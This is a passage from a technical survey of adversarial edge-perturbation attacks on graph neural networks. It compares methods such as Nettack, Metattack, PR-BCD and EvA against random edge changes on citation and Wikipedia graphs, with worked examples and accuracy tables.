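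The five-paper graph shows the difference. Let the target be paper 4, which is blue, and let $W$ be the identity matrix again. Its margin on the clean graph is 0.366. For each of the ten possible flips, the table lists the margin predicted from the gradient and the margin from a full recomputation.

| Flip | Margin predicted by gradient | Exact margin |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 4–5 | 0.135 | −0.094 |
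| Insert 1–4 or 2–4 | −0.221 | 0.058 |
| Insert 1–5 or 2–5 | −0.057 | 0.108 |
| Insert 3–5 | 0.113 | 0.221 |
| Delete 1–2 | 0.338 | 0.329 |
| Delete 1–3 or 2–3 | 0.376 | 0.396 |
| Delete 3–4 | 0.646 | 1.000 |

Deleting paper 4's link to paper 5, its only blue neighbour, has the best exact score and is the only flip that changes the label. The gradient ranks this deletion behind all five insertions and wrongly predicts that four of them would change the label. Zügner and colleagues found the same problem on real data, where the gradient sometimes had the wrong sign, and they argue that this is why a gradient attack did worse than Nettack in their tests.

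Deleting 4–5 leaves paper 5 without any edges, which Zügner and Günnemann's rules forbid. The greedy choice is then to insert 1–4 or 2–4. Either edge leaves a margin of 0.058, so paper 4 is still blue. If the adversary then inserts the other edge, the margin falls to −0.126 and the label changes.

Nettack can also run what Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack, in which the adversary can change edges only at chosen nodes other than the target. For example, inserting edge 1–5 cuts paper 4's margin to 0.108 without changing any of paper 4's own edges. Direct attacks needed fewer changes in their experiments.

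A greedy method never reconsiders a flip, so it can miss the best pair of flips when that pair doesn't include the best single flip. This weakness can't matter with a budget of one flip, and the methods do perform similarly in that case. Ngo and colleagues gave six optimised attacks one flip per target on Cora under evasion. The GCN misclassified between 26% and 32% of the targets, depending on the attack, with standard deviations of about 4 points. Under their simple baseline, L1D-RND, which selects edges by degree and features, it misclassified 13%.

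### Following the gradient through training

Nettack handles poisoning indirectly, by computing its flips on a surrogate trained on the clean graph and assuming they will still do harm after retraining. Zügner and Günnemann designed Metattack to address the two-level problem directly. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, like the learning rate, and computes how the loss after training depends on it.

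Training by gradient descent is a chain of small steps, each of which depends on the graph:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A,X)\big)$$

with $\alpha$ the learning rate. After $T$ steps, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dA}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

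The first term is an edge's effect on the predictions of a trained model, and it is the only term that matters in evasion. The second is the edge's effect on the weights, computed by differentiating through every training step. Zügner and Günnemann also ran the attack without the second term. Changing 5% of Cora-ML's edges then raised the GCN's error by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 7.9 with the full gradient, so nearly all of the damage came through the weights.

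Each pair of nodes then gets the score

$$S(u,v)=(1-2A_{uv})\cdot\frac{d\mathcal L}{dA_{uv}}$$

The factor in brackets is 1 where there is no edge and −1 where there is one. If the derivative is −0.3 at an existing edge and 0.2 at a missing one, the scores are 0.3 and 0.2, so Metattack deletes the existing edge. Before picking the next flip, it trains a new surrogate on the altered graph from random starting weights, using 100 steps of gradient descent. A budget of 399 flips on Cora-ML therefore takes 399 training runs. Computing the exact gradient also requires keeping all 100 steps in memory, so Zügner and Günnemann proposed approximations that sum simpler gradients during training. These used fewer computing resources but usually produced weaker attacks.

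The loss should reflect errors on the unlabelled nodes, whose classes the adversary doesn't know. Metattack uses self-training to estimate them. It trains a surrogate model on the known labels, predicts the others, and treats those predictions as correct. Errors in the predicted labels don't seem to weaken the attack much. Using the true labels instead made the attack more damaging to the GCN on PolBlogs but less damaging on Cora-ML.

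Metattack still relies on gradients for single flips, with the inaccuracy seen in the five-paper graph. It also chooses greedily.

### Edges with fractional values

A different approach plans the whole budget at once. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, assign each of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of nodes a variable $s_i$ that is 1 if the edge flips and 0 if it doesn't. They then let each variable take any value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.4 at a missing edge means an edge with weight 0.4, which the GCN formula can process without trouble. The loss now varies smoothly, so the adversary can improve all the variables together by projected gradient descent (PGD):

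1. Move every $s_i$ a small step in the direction that makes the predictions worse.
2. If the values now add up to more than Δ, subtract the same amount from all of them, setting any that would become negative to 0 and any above 1 to 1, so that the total is exactly Δ. This is the projection.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times.
4. Treat each final $s_i$ as a probability and draw several random sets of flips. Discard the sets that exceed the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest.

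Suppose the budget is one flip and a gradient step has produced the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 for three possible flips. Subtracting 0.3 from each and clipping negative results to 0 gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to the budget of 1. If these were the final values, a random draw would select only the first flip with probability 0.36, only the second with probability 0.16, both with probability 0.24 and neither with probability 0.24. The adversary would discard draws that select both because they exceed the budget.

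Xu and colleagues also describe a poisoning version of the attack. It alternates between a training step, which adjusts the weights to counter the current flips, and an attack step, which adjusts the flips against the current weights. This takes less computation than backpropagating through the entire training run.

PGD needs a variable and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) estimates this at about 20 GB for PubMed's 19,717 nodes. For a citation graph with 169,300 nodes, the full adjacency matrix alone would take 115 GB. The paper proposes projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a random block of node pairs at a time. After each gradient step and projection, it keeps the pairs with values above zero, or only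 the highest-valued half of the block if more than half are above zero, and replaces the rest with new random pairs. Later it stops replacing pairs and only refines their values. Memory use then depends on the size of the block. Most pairs in a very large graph never enter a block, but on small graphs PR-BCD did about as much damage as PGD over a wide range of block sizes.

Geisler and colleagues also showed that the loss can matter as much as the search. Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and earlier attacks mostly replaced it with cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Cross-entropy keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. An adversary who maximises it across a whole graph can therefore spend much of the budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Their replacement for a node of class $y$ with class scores $z_c$ is

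$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq y}z_c-z_y\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the margin with its sign reversed. The tanh curve is steep near zero and flat far from it, so the gradient concentrates on nodes close to changing class. In a greedy attack on PubMed, a loss restricted to correctly classified nodes doubled the drop in accuracy compared with cross-entropy.

Gradient-based solvers on relaxed edges don't always beat a greedy method, although *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes them as much better than the classical one. Geisler and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with a budget of 10% of the edges and losses suited to each method. The GCN kept 64.1% accuracy under a greedy gradient attack, 66.2% under PGD and 64.5% under PR-BCD. The greedy version of their block method was the most damaging, at 62.2%. Against single nodes, though, they found PR-BCD slightly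 stronger than Nettack.

### Search without gradients

Akhondzadeh and colleagues avoid gradients. They object that gradients not only misjudge single flips but also ignore how flips interact. Two flips can each raise the loss alone but lower it together, and the researchers found several such cases for every node they examined on CoraML. Their attack, EvA, is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, each a list of Δ flips, and combines the best ones.

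EvA starts with random lists of edge flips. It applies each list to the graph, runs the model and records the accuracy on the nodes under attack. It keeps the most damaging lists and makes new ones by joining the first part of one list to the last part of another (crossover). It then replaces some flips at random (mutation) and repeats the cycle. To focus the search, EvA requires each new flip to touch a node under attack that the model still classifies correctly, since further changes aimed at a misclassified node would waste budget.

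Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA reduces accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. For a GCN on CoraML, EvA lowered accuracy further than PR-BCD did, by 4 percentage points at a budget of 2%, 14 points at 5% (53.0% accuracy against 66.5%) and 12 points at 20%. At the 5% budget, a basic genetic attack that optimised cross-entropy left the GCN with 78.9% accuracy. Adding only the focused mutations lowered this to 72.5%, while only replacing cross-entropy with accuracy lowered it to 54.0%. Most of the improvement over the basic genetic attack therefore came from optimising accuracy directly. This change can't fully explain the lead over PR-BCD, which already used the tanh loss instead of cross-entropy.

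The advantage also depends on the test. The CoraML figures come from the inductive setup. In a transductive test on the same graph, the GCN's accuracies under EvA and two other attacks were within about 2 points of each other at budgets of 15% and 20%, a difference no larger than the reported uncertainty. In targeted attacks, PR-BCD did better with a single flip and EvA did better with two or more, which is consistent with gradients missing interactions between flips. With up to ten flips per target, PR-BCD failed on 16 CoraML nodes and EvA failed on 2.

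On large graphs, random lists cover very little of the search space, so EvA divides the nodes under attack into groups and attacks each group in turn with a share of the budget. On the citation graph with 169,300 nodes, this lowered accuracy at a 5% budget from 65.2% to 51.6%. Dividing the nodes also helped PR-BCD.

Gradient-free methods can choose edges without a search. *SEA* (Spectral Edge Attacks; Wang, 2025) computes a score for each edge from the trained model and ranks the edges by score. It first builds a second graph by linking each node to the 20 nodes with the most similar hidden representations. It then compares the Laplacians of the two graphs (a Laplacian is the diagonal matrix of degrees minus the adjacency matrix) by solving an eigenvalue problem. The leading eigenvectors give each node a position, and these positions differ much more between neighbours in the original graph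 than between neighbours in the second one. An edge's score is the squared distance between the positions of its two nodes. The deletion attack removes the edges with the lowest scores, and the insertion attack links distant nodes of different classes.

The evidence for SEA is weak. On Citeseer, deleting 5% of the edges lowered a fixed GCN's accuracy from 70.0% to 66.9% when the edges were chosen by score and to 67.9% when they were chosen at random. At 30%, the figures were 65.5% and 67.1%. But accuracy under random deletion fluctuates by about a point as the budget grows, which is nearly as large as most of the differences between the two methods. Wang reports no random control for the insertions, so their effect can't be compared with that of random insertions.

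### What the adversary must know

Ngo and colleagues distinguish three levels of adversary knowledge. A white-box adversary has the model's weights and the labels. A grey-box adversary has the training data and its labels, but not the model, and trains a surrogate. A black-box adversary has neither weights nor labels. The table shows what each attack needs as published. In all of them, the adversary also has at least part of the graph and its features. This includes ReWatt, which attacks the classification of whole graphs.

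| Attack | Access to the model | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | None; uses a linearised GCN as surrogate | Training labels and the target's class, which may be a prediction |
| Metattack | None; uses a similar surrogate | Training labels; predicts the rest |
| PGD, PR-BCD | Weights and gradients | Classes of the nodes under attack |
| EvA | Predictions for a very large number of altered graphs | Classes of the nodes under attack |
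| SEA | Hidden representations | None for deletions; true classes for insertions |
| ReWatt | Predicted class of each altered graph | None |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues call EvA a black-box attack because all it needs from the model is its output. But it also needs labels to compute accuracy, so it doesn't meet Ngo and colleagues' definition of a black-box attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues concede that the number of queries may be unrealistic. A real service might notice someone submitting thousands of slightly different versions of one graph.

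An adversary can choose damaging edge changes without knowing the whole graph. Nettack still did considerable damage when given only the 10% of Cora-ML closest to the target, although its influencer version needed about 75%. Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack on a subgraph with 30% of the nodes, copied its edge flips into the full graph, and still raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML by 4.6 points with a budget of 10%.

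An attack transfers if flips computed on one model also cause errors in another. Nettack had a generous budget of two more flips than the target had neighbours. After its flips and retraining, a GCN classified only 1% of the targets on Cora-ML correctly. DeepWalk, which represents nodes by random walks and ignores their features, classified 2% correctly, and a column network, another kind of GNN, still classified 17% correctly.

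It is harder to establish how much an adversary loses by using a surrogate. Geisler and colleagues compared PR-BCD, run directly on each model, with SGA, which uses a simplified GCN as its surrogate. On Cora-ML under evasion, with as many flips as the target had neighbours, PR-BCD succeeded on 96% of the GCN's targets and SGA on 82%. When both attacked the simplified GCN, SGA's own surrogate, the rates were 97% and 95%. This suggests most of the 14-point difference came from the mismatch between the surrogate and the GCN. With half as many flips, however, PR-BCD led by 14 points on both models, so the mismatch can't explain its lead at that budget. SGA also confines its flips to a small subgraph, which may have lowered its success rate.

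### When every deletion needs an insertion

All the node-classification attacks above spend their budget on flips in any mixture. Rewiring adds the condition that deletions and insertions must be equal in number. With fractional edges, the budget splits into two equal parts:

$$\sum_{\{u,v\}\in E}s_{uv}=\sum_{\{u,v\}\notin E}s_{uv}\le\frac{\Delta}{2}$$

A greedy method has to score pairs of flips, each a deletion and an insertion, instead of single flips. Cora has 5,278 edges and 3,660,000 missing edges, so there are 19.3 billion possible pairs for the first move, compared with 3.67 million single flips. An adversary could pick the best deletion and the best insertion separately, but that ignores the interaction between them.

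Ma and colleagues' definition of rewiring limits the choice further, because the deleted and inserted edges must share a node. It also requires the new neighbour to be two steps away. Without that second condition, Cora would have about 28 million possible rewirings. PGD's separate variables can't link a particular deletion to a particular insertion, so the adversary would need a variable for each rewiring.

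The extra conditions can protect a node. The five-paper graph allows 12 rewirings under Ma and colleagues' definition, and two of them leave paper 5 without edges. Of the other ten, the most damaging to paper 4 are the earlier example, which replaces 1–2 with 1–4, and its mirror image, which replaces 1–2 with 2–4. Paper 4 remains blue under both, with a margin of 0.061, whereas two insertions, which also use two flips, changed its label. Deleting 1–2 worked against the adversary, since inserting 1–4 alone gives a smaller margin of 0.058.

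Ma and colleagues built an attack called ReWatt around their rewiring operation. It uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good sequences of choices. At each step, ReWatt chooses an edge, then the end that will keep a link, and then that end's new neighbour. It receives a reward of 1 if the predicted class changes and a small penalty otherwise. ReWatt has access to each graph and its features, but it receives only the predicted class from the model under attack. It uses its own GCN to choose the rewirings, and it learns on one set of graphs before it attacks others.

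ReWatt changes the predicted class of a whole graph, and Ma and colleagues did not test it on node classification, so its success rates cannot be used to estimate how many nodes a GCN or GraphSAGE would misclassify after rewiring. In their largest dataset, which contains graphs of Reddit discussions, one rewiring changed the predicted class of 14.4% of the graphs, compared with 9.5% for an earlier reinforcement-learning attack that could make two edge flips of any kind. When allowed to rewire up to 3% of the edges, ReWatt succeeded on 38.7% of the graphs and random rewiring on 21.6%. Allowing ReWatt to choose new neighbours anywhere in the graph raised its success rate to 42.8%.

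## How much accuracy is lost under each kind of change?

On standard citation graphs, a GCN loses about one percentage point of accuracy when 5% of the edges change largely at random. When an adversary chooses the same number of changes, the GCN loses 6 to 13 points in the stronger tests. Both figures depend on the graph, the attack, and whether the model is trained before or after the change.

### Metattack against DICE

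Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 experiments are still a useful comparison because they tested the attack, Metattack, and the control, the partly random DICE, with the same budgets, splits and limits on node degrees. These are poisoning experiments because the GCN was trained on each altered graph. The table gives the percentage of test nodes that the GCN misclassified. Its error on the clean graphs was 16.6% on Cora-ML, 28.5% on Citeseer and 6.4% on PolBlogs.

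| Graph | Budget | Error under DICE | Error under Metattack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 1% | 16.6 | 17.0 | 0.4 |
| Cora-ML | 5% | 18.0 | 24.5 | 6.5 |
| Cora-ML | 10% | 19.5 | 34.5 | 15.0 |
| Citeseer | 1% | 28.4 | 29.2 | 0.8 |
| Citeseer | 5% | 28.9 | 34.6 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | 10% | 29.7 | 38.6 | 8.9 |
| PolBlogs | 1% | 7.7 | 11.4 | 3.7 |
| PolBlogs | 5% | 11.2 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
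| PolBlogs | 10% | 14.4 | 26.1 | 11.7 |

At 5% on Cora-ML, Metattack's 399 flips caused about 200 extra errors among the roughly 2,529 test nodes, or one for every two flips. DICE caused about 35, or one for every eleven flips. The difference between the two methods' accuracy losses at 5% is 82% of Metattack's loss on Cora-ML, 93% on Citeseer and 70% on PolBlogs.

At a 1% budget, the gap between the attack and the control is very small on the two citation graphs, and on Cora-ML their confidence intervals overlap. PolBlogs already has a clear gap at 1%. Its nodes have no features, so the GCN can use only the edges, and even DICE, whose changes are partly random, more than doubled the GCN's error at 10%.

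Raising the budget from 5% to 10% more than doubled the gap between the errors under DICE and Metattack on Cora-ML. On PolBlogs, the gap barely changed because both errors rose by similar amounts. Doubling a gap measured at 5% would therefore give a poor estimate of the gap at 10% on either graph.

On Citeseer, the 5% attack lowered the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 65.4%, below the feature-only baseline. Under DICE, its accuracy was 71.1%.

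The table uses the self-training version of the attack, and other versions give different gaps. At a 10% budget, a version that only maximises the loss on the labelled nodes did more damage on Cora-ML, where the error reached 37.3%, and less on Citeseer, where it reached 31.8%. At a 5% budget, shortening the surrogate's training from 100 steps to 10 raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 24.5% to 29.7%, which would widen the gap from 6.5 points to 11.7, but it weakened the attack on Citeseer and PolBlogs.

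Zügner and Günnemann also adapted Nettack, Zügner and colleagues' attack on single nodes, by aiming each edge flip at a randomly chosen unlabelled node. With flips equal to 5% of Citeseer's edges, this raised the GCN's error to 31.9%, which is about three points higher than under DICE and three lower than under Metattack. The adapted attack did not finish within three days on the other two graphs.

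At 5%, the gap between DICE and the attack was smallest on PubMed, at 1.1 points. The GCN's error was 13.8% on the clean graph, 15.3% under DICE and 16.4% under the attack, an approximate version of Metattack that trained the surrogate for only 30 steps. The small gap could mean that PubMed is hard to attack or that the approximation was weak. The second is more likely, because the targeted tests below show a larger gap on PubMed than on Cora or Citeseer.

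### Fixed weights and retrained weights

All of these losses include the effect of retraining on the altered graph. Zügner and Günnemann separated that effect in their test with 25% of Cora-ML's edges altered. They took the weights trained on the original graph and those trained on the altered graph, and tested each set on both graphs. The table shows the GCN's accuracy in each case.

| | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the altered graph |
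|---|---|---|
| Run on the clean graph | 85% | 52% |
| Run on the altered graph | 83% | about 40% |

Changing only the graph lowered accuracy by 2 points, while changing only the weights lowered it by 33. Changing both lowered it by about 45, roughly 10 more than the two separate losses added together. Zügner and Günnemann conclude that the attack works by disrupting training. Restoring the original graph afterwards would still leave the GCN far below its normal accuracy unless it was retrained.

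Attacks designed for fixed weights reduce accuracy far more, so these results don't show that a trained GCN can withstand evasion. Geisler and colleagues ran two such attacks, PR-BCD and its greedy variant, directly on a trained GCN, also on Cora-ML. The table gives the accuracy after each attack, compared with 82.7% on the clean graph.

| Budget | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
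| Greedy variant | 78.9% | 69.9% | 61.9% | 47.5% | 33.3% | 14.8% |
| PR-BCD | 79.2% | 70.4% | 63.5% | 47.8% | 30.9% | 14.1% |

With 25% of the edges changed, a GCN with fixed weights was less than 48% accurate here, compared with 83% under Metattack. At 100%, or as many flips as the graph has edges, it was about as accurate as random guessing among seven classes.

At 5%, the greedy variant lowered accuracy by 12.8 points, compared with 7.9 for Metattack. This gap isn't evidence that evasion is more damaging than poisoning, because Geisler and colleagues' attacks used the trained weights and the true labels of the test nodes, while Metattack had neither. The GCNs also trained on different numbers of labels, 20 per class in one case and 10% of all nodes in the other.

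No equally direct figure for random changes is available to compare with the 12.8 points. If random changes reduced a fixed GCN's accuracy about as much as DICE reduced a retrained one's, the gap at 5% would be around 11 points, but this is only a rough estimate because it mixes results from fixed and retrained models.

An evasion attack by Geisler and colleagues had a similar effect on a much larger graph, with 2.4 million products. Changing only about 2% of the edges was enough to bring accuracy below 60%, the level of a feature-only network, which ignores the edges.

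### An attack that did little damage

Some edge changes described as adversarial barely lower a GCN's accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, tested a simple evasion attack on Citeseer. For each correctly classified test node, the attack finds the node of another class with the most similar hidden representation in the GCN and adds an edge between the two. Adding 5% more edges this way lowered the accuracy of a fixed GCN by 0.8 points, from 68.4% to 67.6%. At 10%, the loss was 1.4 points.

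Accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points, because the attack ran out of edges to add. It found only 678, about 15% of the number in the original graph. That is nearly one for each of the roughly 684 test nodes that the GCN had classified correctly, so almost all of those nodes gained a neighbour from a wrong class. Even so, the number of correct predictions fell by only about 22.

A possible reason is the rule for picking the new neighbour. If the new neighbour's hidden representation is almost the same as the target's, adding it to the target's sum changes the result very little. A node less similar to the target might lower accuracy more.

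Wang reports no random control, so the experiment doesn't measure the gap between adversarial and random changes. In the earlier SEA tests, which also used a fixed GCN on Citeseer, deleting 5% of the edges at random lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. The comparison is limited because insertions and deletions are different changes, and because Wang reports the best test accuracy over 200 rounds of training, which makes small differences less reliable. Still, these results don't suggest that this attack does more harm than random changes. Someone who used it alone to measure robustness would conclude that GCNs are nearly immune to changed edges, even though Metattack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer by 6.1 points at the same budget.

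### How much random change does the same damage?

The gap can also be expressed as the number of random changes that would reduce accuracy as much as a few adversarial ones. In *Topology-Aware Gaussian Graph Repair for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, Goel and Kanniainen (2026) deleted or added edges uniformly at random, trained a GCN on the result with 20 labels per class, and averaged its accuracy over five runs.

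| Graph | Clean | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | 50% added | 90% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.9% | 78.0% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 67.9% |
| Cora-ML | 82.7% | 80.3% | 76.1% | 74.0% | 69.7% |
| Citeseer | 65.9% | 65.3% | 61.9% | 60.7% | 56.5% |
| PubMed | 76.5% | 74.4% | 73.1% | 70.0% | 68.1% |

Deleting a quarter of the edges lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points. On Cora, a quarter is about 1,320 edges, and deleting them lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. Adding edges usually reduced accuracy more than deleting the same number. At 50%, additions lowered accuracy on PubMed by 6.5 points and deletions by 3.4. Additions also did more damage on Cora-ML and Citeseer, but the differences were smaller, and on Cora the two losses were practically equal. Most standard deviations are between one and two points, so only the PubMed difference is large by comparison.

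On Cora-ML, adding 50% more edges at random lowered GCN accuracy by 8.7 points. Metattack lowered it by 7.9 points by changing 5% of edges, so random additions took roughly ten times as many edge changes to do similar damage. Both GCNs were trained on the altered graph, and their clean accuracies were within a point of each other. But the versions of Cora-ML differ slightly, with 2,995 nodes in one and 2,810 in the other, and Zügner and Günnemann's GCN had more labels, so the factor of ten is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

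Geisler and colleagues' evasion results imply a larger factor. Their GCN, also trained with 20 labels per class, fell from 82.7% accuracy on the clean graph to 69.9% when an adversary changed 5% of the edges. In Goel and Kanniainen's tests, it took 90% random additions to lower accuracy to nearly the same level, 69.7%. This comparison is less fair to the attacked GCN, which could not adapt to the adversary's changes, while Goel and Kanniainen's GCN could adapt to the random edges during training.

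These results also suggest that random changes cause little loss at typical attack budgets. If the loss from random additions on Cora-ML grew linearly up to 50%, it would be about 0.9 points at 5%. DICE caused a loss of the same order, 1.4 points, even though it uses the class labels.

The GCN still benefited somewhat from the edges even under the heaviest random noise. With 90% more edges, it classified 67.9% of Cora's test nodes correctly, whereas the feature-only network in Kipf and Welling's experiment reached 55.1% with the same number of labels.

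Edge errors can also be systematic without anyone intending harm. *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (Coşkun, Siegl et al., 2025) studies this for GNNs that classify whole graphs, such as a patient's gene activity on a network of interacting genes. One test detaches nodes from their own cluster and connects them to another, which imitates a systematic mistake in the source data. On synthetic data whose edges carry useful information, GNNs tolerated small amounts of random error better than systematic error. The tests also gave early signs that false edges do more harm than missing ones, which agrees with most results in the table above.

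Coşkun and colleagues got a different result on real data. When they classified cancer subtypes, heavily altering the gene network hardly changed the accuracy of the GNNs, which were no better than simple models without a network. Accuracy may therefore fall only slightly under random changes because the edges weren't helping in the first place. This explanation doesn't apply to Cora, where the edges add about 26 points of accuracy.

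### One flip per target

A few edge changes can be enough to alter a single prediction, which is hard to see when changes are reported as a percentage of the whole graph. The table shows the percentage of targets that the GCN misclassified when Ngo and colleagues allowed one edge flip per target. L1D-RND is the control, and the other columns give the least and most damaging of six optimised attacks. The six include GOttack, which chooses edges by the structural roles of the nodes they join.

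| Graph | Setting | L1D-RND | Least damaging attack | Most damaging attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | evasion | 13.2 | 26.3 (SGA) | 32.1 (PR-BCD) | 18.9 |
| Cora | poisoning | 15.5 | 29.3 (SGA) | 33.5 (Nettack) | 18.0 |
| Citeseer | evasion | 15.2 | 23.5 (SGA) | 34.5 (PR-BCD) | 19.3 |
| Citeseer | poisoning | 16.3 | 25.2 (SGA) | 36.4 (Nettack) | 20.1 |
| PubMed | evasion | 10.9 | 29.6 (PR-BCD) | 35.9 (GOttack) | 24.9 |
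| PubMed | poisoning | 9.7 | 29.6 (PR-BCD) | 35.6 (GOttack) | 25.9 |
| Squirrel | evasion | 24.9 | 1.9 (Nettack) | 69.9 (PR-BCD) | 44.9 |
| Squirrel | poisoning | 34.7 | 2.8 (Nettack) | 70.3 (PR-BCD) | 35.6 |
| Chameleon | evasion | 21.9 | 3.1 (Nettack) | 62.4 (FGA) | 40.5 |
| Chameleon | poisoning | 35.6 | 7.9 (Nettack) | 66.4 (FGA) | 30.8 |

The rates on Cora under evasion correspond to 99 errors out of 750 (13.2%) for the control, L1D-RND, and 241 for PR-BCD, with 50 targets in each of 15 runs. L1D-RND did about as much damage as fully random flips when the budget was one flip, so 13.2% is close to the error rate under fully random flips. On the three citation graphs, even the least damaging attack caused clearly more errors than the control.

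The 19-point gap for targeted attacks is measured on selected targets, each with its own edge flip, while Metattack's 6.5 points are measured on all test nodes under a shared budget. A fifth of Ngo and colleagues' targets also come from the nodes with the smallest margins, which are the easiest to push into another class. The two figures therefore don't show that targeted attacks are three times as effective as Metattack.

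The choice between evasion and poisoning matters much less here than in the weight-swap test. On the citation graphs, the largest gap changes by about a point at most. With one flip, Nettack's error rate averaged 27.8% under evasion and 32.5% under poisoning across four undefended models and the three citation graphs. A single flip near one target can hardly disrupt the training of the whole model, so most of the damage must come from the change to the target's neighbourhood.

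### Heterophilous graphs

The last four rows of the table are for Squirrel and Chameleon, two heterophilous graphs of links between Wikipedia pages. The gaps are much larger than on the citation graphs, but the figures vary far more between runs. L1D-RND caused errors on 24.9% of Squirrel's targets under evasion, with a standard deviation of 33 points, so in some runs it did almost nothing and in others it changed a large share of the predictions. PR-BCD's standard deviation on the same graph was 11 points. The 45-point gap between the two probably has the right sign, but its size is very uncertain.

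Ngo and colleagues emphasise how well their simple baseline, L1D-RND, does on heterophilous graphs. They ranked seven methods by damage and averaged the ranks over models and budgets. L1D-RND came last on the homophilous graphs, with an average rank of 6.27, but second on the heterophilous ones, with 2.33 to FGA's 1.92. This ranking doesn't hold for the GCN with one flip, where PR-BCD and FGA each caused at least twice as many errors as L1D-RND under evasion and nearly twice as many under poisoning.

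The baseline ranks better partly because other attacks failed. Nettack was the strongest attack overall on the homophilous graphs, but it changed the GCN's prediction for only 1.9% of Squirrel's targets. A study that used only Nettack on Squirrel would report a gap of minus 23 points, which would suggest that choosing edges carefully works worse than choosing them by a crude rule. PR-BCD's result on the same graph shows that the gap comes from Nettack's weakness there.

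The first flip caused more errors on heterophilous graphs than on homophilous ones, but further flips added fewer. Averaged over the seven methods and the undefended models, one flip per target caused errors on 34.0% of targets on the heterophilous graphs and 27.8% on the homophilous ones. With five flips, the rates were 46.9% and 52.2%. Which kind of graph appears more fragile therefore depends on the number of flips per target.

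### Larger graphs and the missing matched test

On a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, Ngo and colleagues could complete only three methods within their 120-hour limit. The table shows the GCN's error rate on the targets under evasion, measured on a single split.

| Flips per target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 16.0% | 30.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 36.7% |
| PR-BCD | 23.3% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 39.3% |
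| SGA | 36.7% | 48.7% | 56.0% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

At every budget, SGA lowers accuracy by 18 to 22 points more than the control. For PR-BCD, that difference shrinks from 7 points to about 3 at five flips, so testing with PR-BCD alone would have shown almost no gap there.

PR-BCD did far better on the same graph in Geisler and colleagues' tests. With a quarter as many flips as the target had neighbours, it changed 92% of the GCN's predictions, compared with 58% for SGA. They ran it directly on the GCN under attack, whereas Ngo and colleagues ran it on a surrogate. Ngo and colleagues also allowed at most five flips for each of the best-connected nodes they targeted, while a quarter of such a node's neighbours can be hundreds of edges. The disagreement is too large to be due to chance, but we can't tell from these experiments how much of it comes from each difference.

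Ngo and colleagues ran the same test on GraphSAGE, so theirs is the closest of these experiments to a matched comparison of the two models, but it measures flips at selected nodes rather than the rewiring of a fixed share of edges. Goel and Kanniainen changed fixed shares for both models, but only at random. Zügner and Günnemann compared adversarial and random changes but did not test GraphSAGE. None of these studies rewires the same fraction of edges both adversarially and at random for both models, so that comparison has to combine results from tests with different splits, budgets and controls.

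These attacks also did not have to delete an edge for each one they inserted. Metattack mostly inserted edges, so with that requirement its lead over random rewiring could be smaller than the 6.5 points measured on Cora-ML.

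## Why do chosen edges do more damage than random ones?

Random changes are spread across the graph, and most nodes can gain one misleading neighbour without changing predicted class. An adversary can instead give a few nodes several misleading neighbours each, and this concentration could by itself make chosen edges more damaging than random ones.

### A worked example

Cora's main component, the largest set of papers with a path between every two of them, has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges. Rewiring 5% of the edges creates 253 new ones, which have 506 ends, or about 0.2 per node. Suppose a typical node changes class once it gains three neighbours from wrong classes.

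If chance picks both ends of every new edge, and the seven classes are equal in size, six in seven new edges join different classes. A node then gains on average

$$\lambda=\frac{506}{2485}\cdot\frac67\approx0.175$$

wrong-class neighbours. The number at any one node roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events coincide:

$$P(\text{three or more})=1-e^{-\lambda}\left(1+\lambda+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)\approx0.00078$$

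That is about two nodes out of 2,485. An adversary who uses three edges on each target can change the predicted class of 84 nodes. If the adversary connects targets to each other, so that each edge helps misclassify the nodes at both ends, the total is 168.

The calculation ignores the 253 deleted edges and any effects two steps away. It also assumes fixed model weights and the same threshold for every node. The table shows results for different thresholds.

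| Wrong-class edges needed | Nodes changed by chance | Adversary, one target per edge | Adversary, two targets per edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 | 253 | 506 |
| 2 | 34 | 126 | 253 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 84 | 168 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 63 | 126 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 50 | 101 |

If one edge were enough to change a node's predicted class, random rewiring would do nearly as well as the best adversary, and better than an adversary who uses only half of the edge ends. Random rewiring falls behind once a node needs two edges, and the gap grows quickly as that number rises. Doubling the number of edges needed halves the number of nodes the adversary can change, but random rewiring changes a node only if all the edges it needs happen to land on it.

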